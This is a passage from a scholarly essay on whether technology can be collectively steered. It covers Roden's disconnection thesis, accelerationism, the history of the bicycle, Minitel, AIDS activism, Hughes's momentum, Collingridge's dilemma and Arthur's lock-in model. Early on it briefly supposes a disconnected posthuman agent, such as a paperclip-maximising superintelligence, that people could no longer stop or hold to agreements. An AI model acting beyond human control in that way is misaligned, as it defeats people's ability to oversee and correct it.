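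### The disconnection thesis

Roden's (2013) most extreme case is a technology that no longer needs human beings. *The Disconnection Thesis* begins from the fact that people and their technologies already depend on each other. Cities and financial markets can't run without human beings, whom Roden calls "obligatory" components, and people can't do long division without the numerals and routines their culture has taught them. He calls this network the Wide Human. It includes toothbrushes, mobile phones and domesticated animals as well as people.

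According to the disconnection thesis, something is posthuman if it now acts outside this network but it or its ancestors originated there. The ancestry can be biological, technical or both, so the thesis covers altered human beings as well as machines. It applies only to agents. An abandoned ship no longer has a function for anyone, but it does not count as posthuman, because it doesn't do anything.

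Roden wanted an idea of agency that would not assume that every agent thinks as people do. He therefore defines a minimal agent as a system that maintains itself. Its functional autonomy is its capacity to use the world to survive, while becoming useful to other things in turn. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy, and learning a skill increases it. An agent could have a great deal of it without sharing any human norm or even taking part in a society. One of Roden's examples is a solitary superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips.

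A disconnected agent would be an extreme case of second-degree separation. It would not need people's work, so they could no longer stop it by refusing to work, and they might have no way to hold it to an agreement. But Roden claims only that such agents are possible, which is not evidence that any existing technology is out of control. An ammonia plant, for example, will stop without operators, customers and a supply of gas.

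A system that depends on people can still be outside their control. A financial market depends entirely on human beings, yet no trader can stop a panic alone, and the traders may be unable to stop it together. Roden's argument about complex systems concerns cases like this, where everyone still takes part. The disconnection thesis concerns what would happen if human participation were no longer necessary. Someone could accept either claim without the other.

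Roden also thinks disconnection would raise an unusual problem for collective decisions. People have a duty to consider what their technology may lead to, but posthumans might differ from them so much that nobody could judge posthuman lives in advance. He concludes that people could evaluate such lives only by seeing them emerge, and so have an interest in making or becoming posthumans. This doesn't follow, because people also have an interest in knowing how a new epidemic would spread, but that gives them no reason to start one. A group has a reason to delay when it can't evaluate an outcome beforehand and might not be able to reverse it.

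### The accelerationist reply

Left accelerationists draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the fact that techniques can outlive their original purposes. They argue that if a technology's original purpose doesn't fix what it can do, people can repurpose technology built for profit. According to *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, the critic Benjamin Noys coined the term "accelerationism" in 2010 for writers who hoped to get beyond capitalism by intensifying it. The British philosopher Nick Land had taken that idea furthest in the 1990s, when he welcomed a runaway capitalism that would eventually discard human beings.

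Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams reclaimed the word "accelerationism" for the left in their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013). They wrote that the material platform of the present economy "needs to be repurposed towards common ends" rather than destroyed. For example, a supermarket chain uses computers to predict how much milk each town will buy, in order to make a profit. A public food service could use the same predictions to waste less milk or keep prices low.

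Williams (2013), in the *e-flux* essay *Escape Velocities*, insists that only political action, not new technology alone, can bring about this change. To deal with complexity, he proposes that people model a range of possible outcomes, act, and adjust when something unexpected happens. This gives up the older ideal of mastery, which assumed that people could know everything about a system and calculate its future. If he is right, being unable to foresee what a system will do is a reason to experiment, not to give up trying to control it.

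The philosophers Ray Brassier and Reza Negarestani explain how a group might keep its norms up to date. For Brassier, being free means acting on rules that one can also state and revise. Negarestani describes reason as a collective activity in which people commit themselves to something, work out what follows and then revise the commitment. O'Sullivan's *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis* quotes Negarestani comparing this to plotting a route across a landscape that nobody has fully surveyed, where travellers have to choose another route if the first fails. On this view, a society that can make new norms when new uses appear does not need a norm that covers every technique in advance.

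Roden objects that skilled people often cope with the unexpected without following rules, and he takes his evidence from jazz. The pianist Herbie Hancock recalled playing a note he was certain was wrong during a performance with Miles Davis, who then responded in a way that made it sound right. Roden argues that no musical rule explains this. If Hancock had known a rule that allowed the note, he would not have heard it as a mistake, and he could not have learned one from a single surprising reply. Roden thinks that agents in fast-changing technical systems are in a similar position and should protect their ability to acquire new aims instead of trying to hold technology to fixed ones.

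The story is good evidence that coping doesn't always require a rule, but it gives little support to the claim that nobody can steer, because Davis steered the performance. He neither foresaw nor controlled the note, but he changed what it led to. The difference between a band and a society matters more. A few musicians who can hear each other can adjust in seconds without discussing it. Millions of strangers who want less nitrogen in their rivers can't coordinate that way, and will probably need the explicit rules that Brassier and Negarestani emphasize.

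Accelerationists also struggle to say who would do the steering. *A Marxist heresy?* distinguishes speeding up from steering, and asks who the "we" is in Brassier's appeals to collective action. Negarestani describes how a group could reason together well, but that description does not bring such a group into existence. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, reports that left accelerationism has faded as a movement, while the name survives among violent far-right activists and in "effective accelerationism", a corporate movement that wants to develop AI without regulation. Noys blames the decline partly on uncritical thinking about technology, since accelerationists had largely replaced a blanket fear of it with blanket enthusiasm. This decline doesn't show that the movement's claim about repurposing was false, and Vaccari (2020), in *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics*, treats that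 claim as an open question.

### What each side has to show

To make his case against collective control, Roden needs cases in which a group had a settled aim and a fair chance to act on it but still repeatedly lost control of the technique, perhaps because others copied it faster than the group could respond. Showing that a technique's future uses are unpredictable is not enough. The cases would also have to be typical. A technique that requires little more than a recipe and a kitchen is much harder to control than one that requires a high-pressure chemical plant.

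The accelerationists have to show that a particular system would serve its new purpose without continuing to promote the old one. Software that predicts demand for milk from past sales has no data on families who could never afford milk, so a public food service would need different data and perhaps a different design. Repurposing a system may also become too expensive once many people depend on it as it is, a problem called lock-in. The accelerationists also have to identify a group that can form a common aim and act on it.

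The history of nitrogen gives the accelerationists some support. BASF and the German government converted a fertiliser process to munitions production within about eight months, which shows that people can redirect a large technical system quickly. But officials and managers made that decision in wartime, so it is evidence of control from above more than of a collective intention. A slower case from Alabama comes closer to what the accelerationists want. In 1918 the American government built a second nitrate works near the failed plant at Sheffield, using a different process, to make munitions. After the war Henry Ford tried to buy the site, and two presidents vetoed bills that would have kept it in public hands. Congress settled its purpose in 1933, fifteen years after the works were built, by giving it to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a new public agency that developed fertilisers there.

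## Do human purposes still shape technology after it is built?

Congress gave the Alabama nitrate works a new purpose by passing a law. Defenders of the embedding view think people also reshape technologies less formally, both while engineers are still debating a design and long after customers have bought the product. If they are right, a technique that leaves one human practice usually becomes part of another.

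### How the bicycle got its shape

The best-known evidence for this view comes from the history of the bicycle. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used that history in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984) to introduce an approach they called the social construction of technology. Sociologists of science had begun to explain true and false theories in the same way, without assuming that scientists accept a theory because it is true. Pinch and Bijker wanted to explain successful and failed machines in the same way. A historian who says that the modern bicycle succeeded because it worked better still has to explain what cyclists at the time meant by "worked".

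In the 1870s the usual bicycle was the high-wheeled Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a larger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. The riders were mostly "young men of means and nerve", who rode for sport. Most people thought a woman should ride a tricycle, if anything. In 1885 a magazine told a young reader that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church. Some people opposed bicycles altogether, and threw stones at cyclists or pushed sticks into their wheels.

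Pinch and Bijker define a relevant social group as a set of people who attach the same meaning to a device. They argue that a feature is a problem only if some group finds it one. Young men liked the height of the Ordinary, a high-wheeled bicycle, and according to *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, they rode it to impress women. Women saw it as a machine that caught their skirts and threw them off. Pinch and Bijker call this variation in meaning "interpretative flexibility", and they show that it affected how people built bicycles as well as how they talked about them. Manufacturers who wanted speed made the front wheel larger, and one of the last of these machines, the Rudge Ordinary of 1892, had a 56-inch wheel. Those who worried about safety lowered the wheel or moved the saddle back. Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 had a low front wheel and a chain to the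 back one. It now looks like the ancestor of the modern bicycle, but it failed commercially, while manufacturers were selling some designs that now look like dead ends.

The arguments end when the groups no longer see a problem, which Pinch and Bijker call closure. Sometimes a manufacturer just persuades them that the problem is gone. An 1880 advertisement for a bicycle called the Facile promised "almost absolute safety", although its rider still sat high and well forward. At other times people start using a design to solve a different problem. John Boyd Dunlop developed his air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration, which sporting cyclists did not mind. Some engineers thought the tyre would make bicycles skid, and one reviewer predicted that its looks alone would keep it out of general use. But in 1890 R. J. Mecredy used air tyres to win every British championship for safety bicycles,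 and cyclists who had laughed at them began to want them for speed. By 1898 everyone took it for granted that a "safety bicycle" had low wheels, a chain to the back wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

This history makes it hard to believe that cyclists had only one possible design to discover, but it doesn't show that people can make any design succeed. Cyclists decided that speed mattered, but air-filled tyres would have been faster whatever they decided. Pinch and Bijker explain why people wanted particular things from a bicycle better than they explain why some of those things were easier to achieve.

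People can also change a technology after its design has settled. In the 1970s, some riders in Marin County, California, rebuilt heavy old bicycles with better brakes and more gears so they could race down mountain tracks. Small workshops copied them, then large manufacturers did, and by the 1980s ordinary shops were selling mountain bikes. Rosen (2002), in *Up the Vélorution*, finds that maverick cyclists and designers have often influenced the mainstream in this way. The bicycle is an easy case, though, because someone with a welding torch can build a new kind in a garage and ride it on existing roads.

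### What is a device for?

The American philosopher Don Ihde applied a similar idea to finished devices. In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), he argued that a device has a definite use only in relation to the people who use it. When Australian gold prospectors in New Guinea threw away their empty sardine tins, local people wore them as ornaments on their headdresses. Neither group was mistaken about what a tin is for. Ihde called this "multistability", meaning that a device can have several stable uses, each of which makes sense within some way of life.

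Roden started from much the same fact and concluded that no shared norm could cover every use of a technique. Ihde's example suggests instead that a technique can leave its original practice without escaping human standards altogether. The tin entered a new practice, where people had their own standards for what looked good on a headdress. This is only mildly reassuring, because a new practice can have standards and still be worse than the old one, as when executioners borrowed the intravenous line from medicine.

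The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek developed Ihde's work and emphasized that devices also change what their users want. One of his examples is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The screen shows the foetus enlarged and apart from the mother's body, and parents may begin to think of it as a separate person. Doctors can also look for signs of Down's syndrome, which makes the foetus a possible patient. Parents who learn that the risk is high have to decide whether to have further tests, and perhaps whether to end the pregnancy. Even parents who refuse the scan have made a decision that earlier generations never faced. Brey (2005) reports wide agreement among researchers that new technologies often change people's behaviour, attitudes and social roles, and so are not simply neutral means.

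Ellul might have taken Verbeek's claim that scans help to form parents' wishes as a concession. If the claim is true, those wishes can't be a fully independent check on how doctors use scans. Vaccari calls views like Verbeek's "microsubstantivism". But Verbeek describes the influence of one device in one setting, and people can change the setting. Before 2007, Dutch doctors and midwives told pregnant women under 36 about screening for Down's syndrome only if they asked. Then the government introduced a national programme that offered the information to everyone, and many more parents had to decide about screening. Verbeek thinks people can't escape the influence of their devices but can help decide what it will be, by changing designs and the rules for using them.

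### Who gets to choose the design?

Feenberg accepts the lesson of the bicycle but thinks constructivists such as Pinch and Bijker can't easily explain why some groups have so much more power than others. His *Critical Constructivism* adds an account of management to their theory. Managers have what he calls operational autonomy, the freedom to make technical decisions without consulting the workers and neighbours who will live with the results. They tend to choose designs that preserve this freedom. Suppose a factory owner can buy either a machine that takes years to master or an equally productive one that anybody can learn in a day. The owner has a reason to prefer the simpler machine, because its operators will be easier to replace.

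Later engineers may treat a design choice made for social reasons as simply good practice. Feenberg uses the term "technical code" for the way a design combines social requirements with technical ones. He thinks people can work out a society's priorities from its machines, much as they can estimate how tall people used to be from old chairs.

Soviet factories are a problem for this theory. Their managers had as much control over workers as American managers did, although the Soviet Union had abolished private ownership of industry. Feenberg answers that Soviet planners adopted Western machines and management methods, and the hierarchy came with them. That is plausible, but it means a government can import values it officially rejects, which is what substantivists say happened in Meiji Japan. Soviet leaders also had their own reasons for wanting obedient workers.

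Feenberg hopes that the people whom managers ignore can change the technical code. They usually act once a technology is already in use, over one particular harm, and more often through boycotts, lawsuits and demonstrations than through elections. They use everyday terms, such as the "health" of a river, which experts have to turn into specifications. Feenberg concedes that the public can also make dangerous demands, such as those of the anti-vaccination movement. He thinks the best outcome is a new design that combines the aims of both sides. The electric car, for example, suits both commuters and environmentalists, though it does less for a town that wants fewer cars.

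### How French users changed Minitel

One of Feenberg's main examples of users changing a system from within is Minitel, a French network of small terminals connected to the telephone line. The state telecommunications authority began distributing the terminals on trial in 1981, mainly so that people could look up telephone numbers and other information. By the end of 1985, according to *The Teletel Minitel System in France*, there were 1.3 million terminals, and the authority had lent most of them to users for free.

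Some users of an early service in Strasbourg soon turned a channel meant for technical help into a way to message each other. Private companies copied the idea, and anonymous, often sexual conversation became very popular. In the summer of 1985, heavy traffic brought down the national data network, cutting off banks and government offices. Feenberg points out in *From Information to Communication* that most public networks of this kind failed in other countries. He attributes the French success to design decisions that let users adapt an information service for human communication.

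The users changed much of what people did on the network, but they did not take it over. The authority could still approve or refuse private services. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* explains that the authority's Kiosk billing system collected money from users, paid the companies and kept a share. Thierry (2016), in *De l'abonné au minitéliste*, argues that French telecommunications research helped to create the new uses and the new kind of user, so the change was less of a revolt than it first appears. The people sending messages also had no common plan for the network. Each wanted someone to talk to, and the authority had little reason to stop them because it made money from their conversations. The case therefore leaves open whether users could have kept these uses alive if the authority had tried to stop them.

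### How AIDS patients changed drug trials

American AIDS patients faced much more resistance. In the mid-1980s, researchers tested new drugs by giving some patients a placebo, an inactive pill, and they often barred participants from taking other medicines. Most patients outside the trials could not get the drugs until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them, which usually took years. So for many patients, a trial that researchers had designed to find out whether a drug worked was also the only treatment available.

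Feenberg discusses the patients' campaign in *Alternative Modernity* (1995). Some trial participants took their pills to chemists to find out whether they were placebos, and shared the real ones. In October 1988 the activist group ACT UP demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters. Activists also learned enough virology and statistics to argue with researchers about trial design. By 1992 the government had a scheme for giving experimental drugs to patients who could not join a trial, and the FDA had begun to approve some drugs on early evidence, such as blood-cell counts. Researchers had relaxed many of the restrictions on taking other medicines and given patients seats on the committees that planned government-funded trials. Feenberg thinks the patients brought care back into a practice that had come to treat them mainly as sources of data.

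Companies still decided which drugs to develop and what to charge for them, and the FDA still decided which ones to approve. The activists who gained most influence were largely white, well-educated men, while poorer patients had much less say. Some activists came to think they had pushed too hard for fast approvals. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which former members of ACT UP had founded, asked the FDA to require a larger trial of a new drug, saquinavir, before approving it. Its members worried that fast approvals left patients and doctors guessing which drugs worked. The activists had more control over the system because they could revise the changes they had won earlier.

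This case nearly passes the steerability test, since a group with a settled aim changed a large technical system within about four years. But the aim was the patients' own, and the rules they wanted to loosen came from an earlier public decision. Congress tightened drug approval in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took, caused thousands of birth defects. Officials who defended the strict rules could say that they were also holding medicine to a collective purpose.

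### Is autonomous technology a myth?

Many people still think of technology as a single autonomous force, even though people change technologies in so many ways. Vaccari argues that this idea survives partly because it hides the choices and interests behind technical change. He collects statements in which technology acts by itself, including the claim that 5G wireless technology will "muck up weather predictions". In 2019 the American communications regulator auctioned radio frequencies close to those that weather satellites use, although NASA and the government's weather scientists had objected. The statement about 5G omits both the regulator's decision and the phone companies' interest in the frequencies.

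According to Vaccari, writers in Silicon Valley have adopted Ellul's picture of technology but made it optimistic. In *What Technology Wants*, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, describes the world's machines as a kind of organism. The engineer Ray Kurzweil predicts a "Singularity", in which technical progress becomes so fast that people merge with intelligent machines. Vaccari points out that believers present this as natural evolution while also calling for deregulated markets, which benefit the few people who control the companies involved. These calls for help from governments weaken the claim that the process is unstoppable.

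This explains why the idea appeals to technology companies, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. Whether Kurzweil's forecast is right doesn't depend on who profits from it. Vaccari's argument also has less force against Winner, who never thought that technology wanted anything. It is hard to see whose interests anyone could be hiding by telling the story of the Skolt Sámi and their snowmobiles.

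Vaccari finds an alternative in the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who thought that machines develop partly according to technical principles. Engineers gradually find designs in which each part does several jobs, a process he called concretization. The fins on a motorcycle engine, for example, both cool the cylinder and strengthen it. Collective choice can't make such a design possible. But Simondon also thought that markets often held machines back by adding superfluous features, and that machines need people to organise them, as musicians need a conductor. His account allows for real limits on what people can design, without a separate force driving history.

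The Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui questions whether there has ever been just one technology. He uses "cosmotechnics" to mean how a culture connects its techniques with its ideas about morality and the natural order. One of his examples is an ancient Chinese story about a butcher whose knife stays sharp for nineteen years because he cuts through the gaps between the joints and never hacks at bone. The butcher explains that he cares about the Way, which goes beyond skill, so judging his technique only by its efficiency would miss what matters to him.

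Hui hopes such traditions can help people imagine a different technological future. They show that people have developed techniques under ideals other than efficiency. It is harder to see how they would change a mobile phone network, because Chinese and French phones must follow the same standards for their owners to call each other. Vaccari raises a practical difficulty for Simondon too. Simondon's reforms would require strong institutions of the kind that Vaccari thinks free markets weaken.

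### Winner's empty black box

Philosophers disagreed about how much they could learn from constructivism. Brey notes in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* that Feenberg adopted some constructivist ideas, while Winner criticised the approach. Constructivists often said that they opened the "black box" of technology, meaning that they examined how devices that other people took as given were made. Winner titled his 1993 reply *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*.

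Winner complained that constructivists explain how a technology came about and then neglect what it does to people. Pinch and Bijker, for example, explain why bicycles got air tyres, but not how women's lives changed once they could ride to the next town alone. Winner thought that researchers who study only the groups that influenced a design will miss the people who had no say in it and the options that nobody put forward. He also objected to the constructivists' habit of not taking sides, which made their work little help to anyone deciding whether a technology was good.

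Pinch did go on to study consequences. In 1996 he and the historian Ronald Kline published a history of the car in the rural United States. Many farmers at first hated the "devil wagon", and some dug ditches across roads to stop it. Later they bought cars and found new uses for them. A farmer could jack up the back of a Model T Ford, run a belt from a wheel, and use the engine to saw wood or drive a washing machine. Companies sold kits for this, but farmers eventually turned to tractors, trucks and electric motors for such jobs. Kline and Pinch showed that constructivists could study how a technology changes its users as well as how users change the technology.

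Winner's complaint about people who have no say is harder to answer. Pinch and Bijker included women who were not expected to ride and villagers who threw stones, so their method isn't limited to manufacturers and customers. But they identify groups by the meaning people give to a device, and people who have never heard of a plan can't give it any meaning. Other sociologists also find this part of the theory underdeveloped. Rosen (1993), in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, argues that Pinch and Bijker say too little about their social groups and separate a device's development from its wider social context. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, want to add social structure to an approach that concentrates on what groups do. Constructivists can accept these criticisms without giving up their history of the bicycle, but the fact that a design could have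 been different is little comfort if the same few people would always have chosen it.

### Whose purposes?

People may direct a technology at every stage without serving the purposes of most of those it affects. From the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a tomato-harvesting machine and bred tougher tomatoes that could survive it. Winner described the results in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). The researchers and the large growers got what they wanted, but the machine was too expensive for most small farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs.

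The embedding view can therefore be true of a system that can't be steered, because finding human purposes behind a design doesn't show that the design would change if the group's aims did. The outcome also doesn't always match what anyone intended. Women got a bicycle they could ride partly because racing men wanted to go faster. That was a lucky accident, but the inequality among the Skolt Sámi came about in much the same way, through people who adopted a machine for narrower reasons.

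Defenders of the embedding view can reply that it helps to know who made the decisions, because people can sue a university but not an autonomous force. In 1979 campaigners for farm workers and small farmers sued the University of California, arguing that it was using public money to benefit large agricultural businesses. They won in a lower court in 1987 but lost on appeal two years later.

Feenberg uses the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, to show how residents and experts can work together. In April 2014 the city began taking its water from the Flint River to save money, and officials failed to add chemicals that would have stopped the water from corroding old lead pipes. Residents noticed the water's colour and smell, and a scientist helped them by testing it for lead. With the result, they could name the cause of a problem that mattered to them because they feared for their children.

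Flint was under the control of a state-appointed emergency manager whom residents could not vote out. In October 2014 a General Motors engine plant arranged to stop using Flint River water because it was corroding metal parts. The following March the city council voted seven to one to stop using the river for everyone else, and the emergency manager refused. The city did not switch back to its previous water source until October 2015, and workers were still replacing lead pipes years later.

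## What makes established systems hard to redirect?

Flint's lead pipes took years to replace because earlier generations had buried them under streets and gardens all over the city. Most large technical systems contain old parts that are similarly hard to replace. Historians, economists and political scientists have tried to explain why such systems are hard to redirect. Unlike Ellul, they don't treat technology as something that acts for itself.

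### How electricity systems gained momentum

The American historian Thomas Hughes compared the electricity systems that engineers and financiers built in Chicago, Berlin and London between 1880 and 1930. The engineers worked from the same physics, but the systems turned out very different because of politics. London's local authorities guarded their independence, and just before the First World War the city had 65 electricity suppliers using ten different frequencies. In Chicago, the businessman Samuel Insull took over one of about 20 competing suppliers in 1892, and by 1907 he had combined them into a near-monopoly.

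*Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, by Hirsh and Sovacool, describes how American utilities kept ordering larger steam turbines because they produced cheaper electricity. Insull's company installed a 5-megawatt turbine in 1905 and a 208-megawatt one in 1929, and by 1972 American utilities were buying 1,300-megawatt turbines. In 2004 prices, household electricity fell from $5.44 a kilowatt-hour in 1892 to ten cents in 1970. *Momentum* explains that serving a wide area was also profitable, because the same generator could drive trams in the morning and light homes in the evening.

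Hughes used the term "momentum" to describe how a large system's "technological, organizational and attitudinal components" tend to keep it growing in the same direction. He borrowed the word from physics, where a moving body keeps moving unless something acts on it. But an electricity system keeps going only because people continue to work for it, lend to it and buy from it. Momentum explains little until we know who those people are and what they would lose if the system changed.

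Hirsh and Sovacool identify the groups that supported America's electric utilities, including the regulators. Bankers profited from lending to the utilities, and manufacturers profited from selling them turbines. Universities, starting with MIT and Cornell, set up degrees to train their engineers. Customers liked the falling prices. Insull was arguing for state regulation as early as 1898, because it would make a private monopoly respectable, reassure lenders and protect utilities from cities that wanted to take them over. The new regulatory commissions had little money to spend on opposing the utilities' lawyers, and they enjoyed their share of the credit for cheap power. Reformers had wanted the commissions to restrain the utilities, but in practice the commissions made the utilities harder to challenge.

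Firms with a large investment in one product also tend to turn down inventions unrelated to it. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, describes the inventor Elmer Sperry, who rarely found an established manufacturer willing to drop a product line it had put skill and money into, so he often had to create a new business as well as a new device. One of his devices was a gyrocompass for ships. Shipbuilders had replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors, and the magnetism from both disturbed ordinary compasses. A captain who preferred the old compass could hardly have relied on it without giving up the iron hull and the motors.

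According to the review *Does Technology Drive History?*, Hughes offered momentum as a middle position between determinism and constructivism. He thought society does more to shape a young system, while a mature system does more to shape society. If so, Pinch and Bijker could be right about bicycles in the 1880s and Winner about the large organisations of the 1970s.

### How American utilities lost their momentum

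In the 1960s, American utilities found that they could no longer make electricity cheaper by building bigger plants. The most efficient turbines turned about 40 per cent of their fuel's energy into electricity, but they and the largest units broke down too often. When fuel prices jumped in 1973, utilities had to ask regulators to let them charge more. Customers who had supported the industry for decades became hostile and used less power.

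In 1978 Congress passed a set of energy laws proposed by President Jimmy Carter. One of them, the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, had an obscure section that encouraged factories to generate electricity and use the leftover steam in their own processes. These small plants could use half or more of the energy in their fuel. The law also encouraged research on wind and solar power, and by 2002 wind turbines were producing electricity for less than five cents a kilowatt-hour. Regulators and politicians had accepted the utilities as natural monopolies, businesses that can serve everyone most cheaply without competitors. That argument looked weak once small producers could match the utilities' prices, and in the 1980s officials began to ask whether more competition would be better.

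Hughes thought that momentum could change through "a confluence of contingency, catastrophe and conversion". The American case fits this description and is good evidence that the system was never autonomous, but weaker evidence that the public could steer it. The law saved some energy, as Congress wanted, but Hirsh and Sovacool describe its effects on the utilities as the least intended of any of Carter's energy laws. It also came when the industry was already in trouble. A similar law in 1950, when bigger plants were still cutting prices every year, might have achieved very little.

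Hughes's account concentrates on how systems grow. In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting extend it to mature systems, which they argue can be rearranged, become the subject of political conflict, or shrink. Momentum therefore need not last, but people who want to change a system may have to wait until its supporters are losing money.

### Collingridge's dilemma

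Systems are easier to redirect before they gain momentum, but societies seldom manage this. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British writer David Collingridge argued that this is because people rarely know what harm a technology will do while it is new and easy to change. By the time they know, "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018).

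Collingridge's example was the car. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that in 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted their effects on the air or on social life. Later generations knew about these effects but found it very hard to do anything about them. Collingridge called this growing resistance to change entrenchment. People adjust other technologies to fit an existing one, so changing it means changing them as well. Many people also earn their living from the fuel supplies and repair shops that Winner had listed among a car's requirements, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* emphasizes that groups with an interest in keeping a technology going later obstruct its control.

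People sometimes fail to control a technology in its early years even when they have been warned of its dangers, although the dilemma makes ignorance look like the main problem at that stage. American companies began selling petrol with added lead in 1923. By 1925, scientists such as Yandell Henderson and Alice Hamilton were warning that it would poison the public, when the companies could still have used something else. The government let them continue. Genus and Stirling note in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that one leading expert of the 1930s, Robert Kehoe, influenced research on lead so strongly that his mistaken threshold became the accepted limit for safe exposure. Collingridge worried about a few experts dominating a field, and about experts whose work served the organisations that commissioned it. In this case, the people who warned about lead had less influence than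 those who dismissed the warning.

Collingridge also described the hedging circle, in which a system's planners make it grow by preparing for growth. Suppose the managers of an electricity company expect demand to double. They fear shortages more than waste, so they build large power stations. To recover the cost, the company sells electricity cheaply, and customers buy electric heaters instead of insulating their houses. Demand then doubles, and the forecast seems to have been right. The hedging circle resembles Winner's reverse adaptation, except that nobody in the company has to be trying to influence what customers want.

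### Should people build technologies that are easier to correct?

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He thought people should instead choose technologies that they could correct cheaply after discovering a mistake, a quality he called corrigibility. He identified several features that make a technology inflexible: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital and depends on specialised infrastructure. He applied these tests to high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. For example, a country with a hundred small power stations can close a dangerous one and keep most of its electricity, which it could not do if it relied on one enormous station.

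Collingridge admitted that flexibility is expensive. The country with a hundred small stations may pay more for its electricity every year, even when nothing goes wrong. Croy argues that this cost undermines the proposal, because if nobody in 1908 could have predicted air pollution, nobody could have worked out how much it was worth paying to be able to correct it. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial, and some goals, such as finding a cure for AIDS, are urgent enough to justify less flexible methods.

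Croy is right that a decision to pay for flexibility needs some prediction, but it needs much less than a list of future harms. People can see that a dam takes ten years to build and that nobody can move it afterwards, and they can guess that a mistake might be serious without knowing what it will be. Croy ends up close to this view. He points out that people in 1990 could foresee the effects of electric cars much better than their great-grandparents could foresee those of petrol cars, so ignorance comes in degrees. When knowledge is scarce, he recommends pursuing several options and making sure some of them are easy to correct.

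Genus and Stirling raise a more political difficulty. Collingridge wanted decisions about technology to include people who are usually left out, but he didn't explain how to identify everyone a technology would affect, or how they could get their way against more powerful groups. Winner's complaint about the people missing from the history of the bicycle applies here too. Even a technology that is easy to correct can stay uncorrected if the people it harms lack the power to get it changed.

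### Arthur's model of lock-in

Momentum and entrenchment are rather loose ideas. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) gave a more exact account, a mathematical model of how people can become stuck with a technology even though each of them chooses sensibly. Economists were so unwilling to accept it that the paper took six years and 14 rewrites, according to IIASA, the research institute where he wrote it. The final version appeared in 1989.

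The model concerns technologies with increasing returns, which become more valuable as more people adopt them. Some improve as users discover faults and engineers correct them, so later buyers get a better machine. With others, people benefit directly from making the same choice. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, which gain more from a track gauge if connecting railways also use it.

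Imagine that farmers are replacing their horses with one of two new tractors, A and B. Each farmer buys when the last horse dies and keeps the tractor for good. Some farms suit A better and some suit B better. For a farmer who prefers B, tractor A is worth *a* on its own merits and tractor B is worth *b*, where *b* is larger than *a*. Each earlier buyer of a tractor adds *s* to its value, because there are more mechanics and spare parts for it. If *m* farmers have already bought A and *n* have bought B, the farmer compares these payoffs:

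- A is worth *a* + *sm*
- B is worth *b* + *sn*

The farmer buys A, despite preferring B, if *a* + *sm* is greater than *b* + *sn*. Rearranging this gives the condition for switching:

*m* − *n* > (*b* − *a*) / *s*

The left side is A's lead in number of users. Suppose *a* is 8, *b* is 10 and *s* is 0.1. The threshold is then (10 − 8) / 0.1 = 20. Farmers who prefer B buy B while A leads by fewer than 20 users, but they buy A like everyone else once the lead is more than 20. Each purchase then adds to A's lead and makes A more attractive to the next farmer, so nobody buys B from then on, a situation called lock-in.

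Chance decides which tractor wins. Suppose the two kinds of farmer are equally common and feel equally strongly about the tractors they prefer. The order in which their horses die then works like a series of coin tosses. Each one raises or lowers A's lead by one, and eventually one tractor is more than 20 ahead. Somebody who knew every farmer's preferences could predict that one tractor would take over, but not which one. If the farmers who liked A felt twice as strongly about it, A would win about two times in three, so a better-liked technology has an advantage in the model but can still lose.

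### What would it cost to switch?

At a lead of 200, a farmer who prefers B values A at 2 less on its own merits but gains 20 from its extra users, so he needs a subsidy of 18 to choose B. A subsidy of 10 would have no effect. Arthur thought this was why small taxes and subsidies, which work well in ordinary markets, fail against lock-in. A large subsidy can work, but it may then drive the other technology out completely, so a government that wants both to survive has a very difficult balance to keep.

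The cost depends heavily on timing. Each farmer who buys B reduces A's lead by one, so the next farmer needs a payment 0.1 smaller. If all the next buyers preferred B, the government would have to pay them 1,629 in total to cut the lead from 200 to 20, after which they would choose B without payment. Starting from a lead of 400, it would have to pay 7,239. Letting the lead double makes the change more than four times as expensive, but the change never becomes impossible.

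With these numbers, the farmers shouldn't want to switch unless they have some further aim, such as keeping A's exhaust fumes out of their villages. Both tractors improve at the same rate, so B would never catch up. But suppose B would improve by 0.2 with each buyer, twice as fast as A, and that 200 farmers have bought A and none has bought B. The next farmer would get 28 from A and only 10 from B, and so buys A. If the next 400 farmers all bought B, they would get 19,960 between them, compared with 19,180 if they all bought A. But the first 180 would get less than if all 400 bought A, and none of them has a reason to go first.

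So farmers acting one by one will stay with A, while a group that could make and keep an agreement might do better. The later buyers could compensate the earlier ones, or a government could tax everyone and pay for the change. Arthur illustrates lock-in with an island where drivers may use either side of the road until one side happens to attract more drivers. No driver can change the custom alone, but in 1967 the Swedish government moved the country's traffic from the left to the right in one morning.

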